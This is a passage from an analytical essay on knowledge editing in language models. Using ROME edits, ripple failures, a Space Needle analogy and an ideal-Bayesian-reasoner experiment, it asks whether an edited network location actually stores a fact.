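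Niu and colleagues are closest to the thick view. They require a successful edit to hold in reverse and under synonyms, and they say that what ROME changes looks like "at-times brittle patterns of token expression". In one example, ROME made GPT-2 XL write "the authors near the taxi drivers is". The error carried over to "the authors near the dancers", but the model still wrote "the pilots near the dancers are". They take this as a sign that the edit changed one association and not the rule of grammar. If the edit were to a fact, changing only one association would be a success, since an edit to the Space Needle's city shouldn't change the Colosseum's. A thick standard therefore needs a separate list of uses for each item that a location might store.

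The intermediate view fits *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which studied how a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They propose that some components store the new fact as changes to their weights, while other components before and after them query the fact and process it. If so, a model could miss a consequence because the processing components fail, even though the fact is stored intact. Meng and colleagues are also close to this view. They tested ROME on rewordings, but they regard a fact and its reverse as stored separately, so changing both takes two edits.

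### The argument from ripple failure

Edited models often give the new answer to a direct question and the wrong answer to questions that depend on it. Someone could use these failures to argue against storage at the edited location:

1. If location L stores fact F, then changing L changes the answers that depend on F.
2. Edits at L leave those answers unchanged.
3. So L did not store F.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises have problems.

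A reference book might give the Space Needle's city both in the tower's own entry on page 12 and in a table on page 80 that lists landmarks with their cities and countries. If an editor changes the city on page 12 to Paris, a reader who looks up the country in the table will still find Seattle and the United States. But page 12 did state the tower's city before the change, so premise 1 is false as it stands.

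Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, suggest that editing a fact in GPT-J can change its answer to a direct question without changing its answers to questions that depend on the fact indirectly. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers the direct question with Hartford but still gives Madrid as the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

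To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at how the unedited model answers each kind of question. With two-step questions, information about the intermediate entity (Spain) peaked at the last token around layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer peaked around layers 21 to 24. Reducing the information about the intermediate entity lowered the probability of the answer, most clearly at layers 17 to 19, while reducing it for an unrelated word had no significant effect. With direct questions, the subject had no such peak. They conclude that GPT-J gets the capital from early MLP layers when the question names Spain, and from deeper ones when it has to infer that the country is Spain. If so, editing the early layers would leave a second copy of the fact in the deeper ones.

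The experiment is stronger evidence for the order of events than for the second copy. To test the deeper MLP layers, the researchers altered a layer's output and then read the answer's probability from that same output, which doesn't test whether the layer turns Spain into Madrid. They also developed an editing method that changes deep layers as well as early ones, and it did much better on multi-step questions. But a successful edit to the deep layers doesn't show that they held the old fact, as the edit to the all-zero matrix showed.

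Nief and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues also found that models can have more than one route to a fact.

### A notebook that infers nothing

A supporter of the argument could restrict premise 1 to facts that have only one record. A notebook is a counterexample to this version too. It has three lines:

- The Space Needle is in Seattle.
- Seattle is in the United States.
- Visitors to the Space Needle pay in dollars.

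If someone changes "Seattle" to "Paris" in the top line, the line about dollars stays the same, because nothing in the notebook connects the two. The notebook also has no line that gives the tower's country, so a reader has to work it out by combining lines. Even so, the top line was the only one that stored the tower's city.

A network can contain both a record of a fact and the machinery for inference and still fail to connect them. Shi's edited models, for example, had the machinery for the second step, but the edit had not given it a usable input. A defender of the thick view might object that a notebook has outside readers, while a language model has to read its own records. Any reader can also look up the meaning of a line of English, whereas a matrix stores "Seattle" only relative to the layers that decode its output. These differences are real, but they don't guarantee that a model's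 records are connected to its machinery for inference.

The objection works better against the thin view. Suppose a record only makes the output layer produce the word "Paris" after one particular sentence, and no other part of the network can use it. Calling this a record of where the tower stands would be an exaggeration. Tests with rewordings and simple consequences help distinguish a stored fact from a stored word, so they provide evidence about what a location stores, even if passing them is not a condition for storing anything.

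The reverse of premise 1 is also unreliable, because a change in some other answer isn't enough to show that L stored F. In networks like those of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, where all the facts share the same weights, changing L can alter answers that have nothing to do with F.

### Altered records and overrides

Premise 2 is about edits at L, but the argument works only if those edits changed L's record of the old fact. An editor can change a reference book by rewriting the Space Needle's entry or by sticking a note on the cover: "If anyone asks for the Space Needle's city, say Paris." Either way, someone using the book to answer that question will say "Paris." But with the note, anyone who opens the book at the entry still reads "Seattle" and draws conclusions from that.

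*CaKE* (2025) describes an edit to particular layers as a kind of gate. If the input at the edited layer matches the edited fact, the gate opens and the model uses the new fact. Otherwise it uses the old one. When the edited fact is the second step of a multi-step question, its subject may emerge only in later layers. ROME edits early layers, so in that case its gate stays closed. WISE edits later layers, so when the edited fact is the first step, the model may have already completed that step with the old answer before it reaches the edit. In line with this, *CaKE* reports that WISE did worse when the edited fact came first than when it came second.

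ROME does more than add a correction alongside the old fact, because the edited matrix no longer gives its old output for the subject's key. But the old fact may survive under a different key or in other layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may also work by changing a step the model needs for recall, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

Undoing the edit would not show whether it had rewritten the record or overridden it, because subtracting the added numbers from the weights brings back "Seattle" in either case. Guo and colleagues' retraining test is more informative and suggests that their edits to traced parts mostly overrode the old facts.

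A weaker conclusion survives these objections. If an edit at L changes the direct answer but leaves the old answer to a dependent question in place, then the model can produce that old answer without using whatever the edit changed. Further tests are needed to tell whether the model has a separate record of the consequence, another record of the fact itself, or an old record that the edit masked but didn't erase.

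Ripple failure is also better evidence about the new fact than about the old one. The model learned that the tower is in Seattle from many kinds of text, while the edit only had to make "Paris" more likely. A supporter of the thick view can reasonably deny that L now stores the fact that the tower is in Paris, but the ripple failure doesn't settle how the model stored the original fact.

### Consequences that an edit leaves open

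Testing an edit's consequences also requires knowing which consequences are correct. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often undetermined. Suppose the new fact is that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They might both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, so the edit doesn't determine what probability the model should now give to "American" as Obama's nationality. Ordinary updates have the same problem. Learning that the British Prime Minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where the Prime Minister lives instead.

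The right conclusion to draw from a new fact can also depend on what else the model has learned, so two reasoners can learn the same fact and rightly draw different conclusions. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the claim "all ravens are black". It is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence for it. Seeing the apple settles whether all ravens are black if it is the last unobserved object in the world, but gives almost no evidence if there are billions of unobserved objects.

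Another of their examples is an edit that places the Space Needle in London. Edits like this usually come without a source or context that would show whether someone moved the tower or an old record was wrong. Nobody could list all the consequences of a more drastic edit, such as one in which the moon is made of cheese.

Even a direct question may have more than one right answer. The expected answer to CounterFact's question about Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", but Hase and colleagues found 13 professions listed for him in a web search.

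Some tests avoid these problems because their answers, such as the tower's new country, follow from the edit and the facts it leaves unchanged. But the thick view requires a record to serve all or most of a fact's uses, and nobody can say what share it serves if many of those uses have no correct answer. Hase and colleagues also point out that if language models are more like databases than reasoners, their developers may be responsible for keeping the entries consistent, which would make the models much like the notebook.

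### A test against an ideal reasoner

To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built a small dataset for which they could calculate what should follow from each edit. They took facts from Wikidata and made some relations depend on others, so that, for example, where a person was educated affects the probability of each occupation. From these facts, they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, some deliberately false, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them. The model memorized more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 true facts.

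Their ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. It estimates where a person studied by counting sentences, after adding one to the count for every possible school. The probability of an occupation is then

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

where the sum runs over all the schools.

For example, suppose there are only two schools, and eight sentences say a person studied at the school of architecture while two say she studied at the school of politics. The probability that she studied architecture is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75. If 70 per cent of architecture graduates and 10 per cent of politics graduates become architects, the probability that she is an architect is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.55. An edit that counts as 1,000 new sentences saying she studied politics raises the probability that she did to 0.99 and lowers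 the probability that she is an architect to 0.11.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by finetuning its MLP matrices with rank-one changes. The table shows how often its answer matched the ideal reasoner's, for edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 |
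| The edited relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The transformer learned the new facts but almost never changed the facts that depended on them. For the dependent facts, the average gap between its probabilities and the ideal reasoner's grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

The design of the ideal reasoner may account for much of this result. The training text stated each person's occupation directly in about ten sentences, but once the ideal reasoner has estimated someone's school, it gives no special weight to the sentences about that person's occupation. The transformer had memorized those sentences, so it could keep giving the old occupation without using the school at all. A different ideal reasoner, one that treated the ten sentences as good evidence about that person, might also have kept the old occupation. Hase and colleagues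 acknowledge that an ideal reasoner can be designed in many ways, and that a larger language model might do better.

The same transformer is a real case similar to the notebook. It memorized many training sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", but apparently without learning what these words mean. Even before any edit, it gave inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences. After an edit, it could complete a sentence with a person's new school and still not identify the completed sentence as true. These failures can't show that the transformer didn't store the facts, because it also failed such tests on facts learned in ordinary training.

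### Degrees of generalization

A yes-or-no criterion has to draw a line somewhere between one wording and every consequence. An alternative is to report how much each kind of use depends on a location. For a type of question u, let

g(L, u) = the share of correctly answered questions of type u that the model gets wrong once L's record is removed

If L held the Space Needle's city, the scores might be 1 for the original prompt, 0.9 for rewordings, 0 for reversed questions and 0.3 for questions about the country. Questions about the tower's height would control for mere access. Supporters of the thin, thick and intermediate views could agree on all these scores and disagree only about which ones a location needs to count as storing the fact.

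Averaging the scores would hide the differences between types of question, and the average would depend mostly on how many questions of each type the test includes. Consequences that are only probable need a separate score, such as the distance between the model's probabilities and an ideal reasoner's.

The scores may also depend on where in the network a fact is stored. Feng and colleagues report that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that learning in each leads to a different form of generalization.

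Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured one kind of generalization on a continuous scale. They call a fact active if it supports learning beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but can't use it to learn something else in a given task. They took a relation that a model already knew, such as the continent of each place, and assigned a random animal to each continent. They then finetuned the model on sentences from an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Italy, for example, shows a crab. The finetuning data did not include the rule behind the emblems. If the model also gives a crab to Munich, which was not in the data, it has probably used its knowledge that Munich and Italy are both in Europe.

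They repeated this with 70 relations in 11 models. Before finetuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer, such as the continent, from the subject's vector. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with the model's later success on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in training text, and the size of the relation. Two sets of facts that a model recalls equally well can therefore differ a lot in how much they help it learn something new.

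These scores describe whole relations, so they can't show whether the Space Needle's city in particular is active. The probe also reads activations, so it can't identify which weights supplied the information. The finding is a correlation, since nobody changed how readable a relation was to see whether generalization changed with it.

How much generalization to require also depends on what someone wants to do with the fact. An engineer removing a person's home address from a model has to apply the thin standard, because the address leaks if even one prompt still produces it. An engineer updating the name of a prime minister needs the edit to change most of the answers that depend on the name, not just the answer to the original question.
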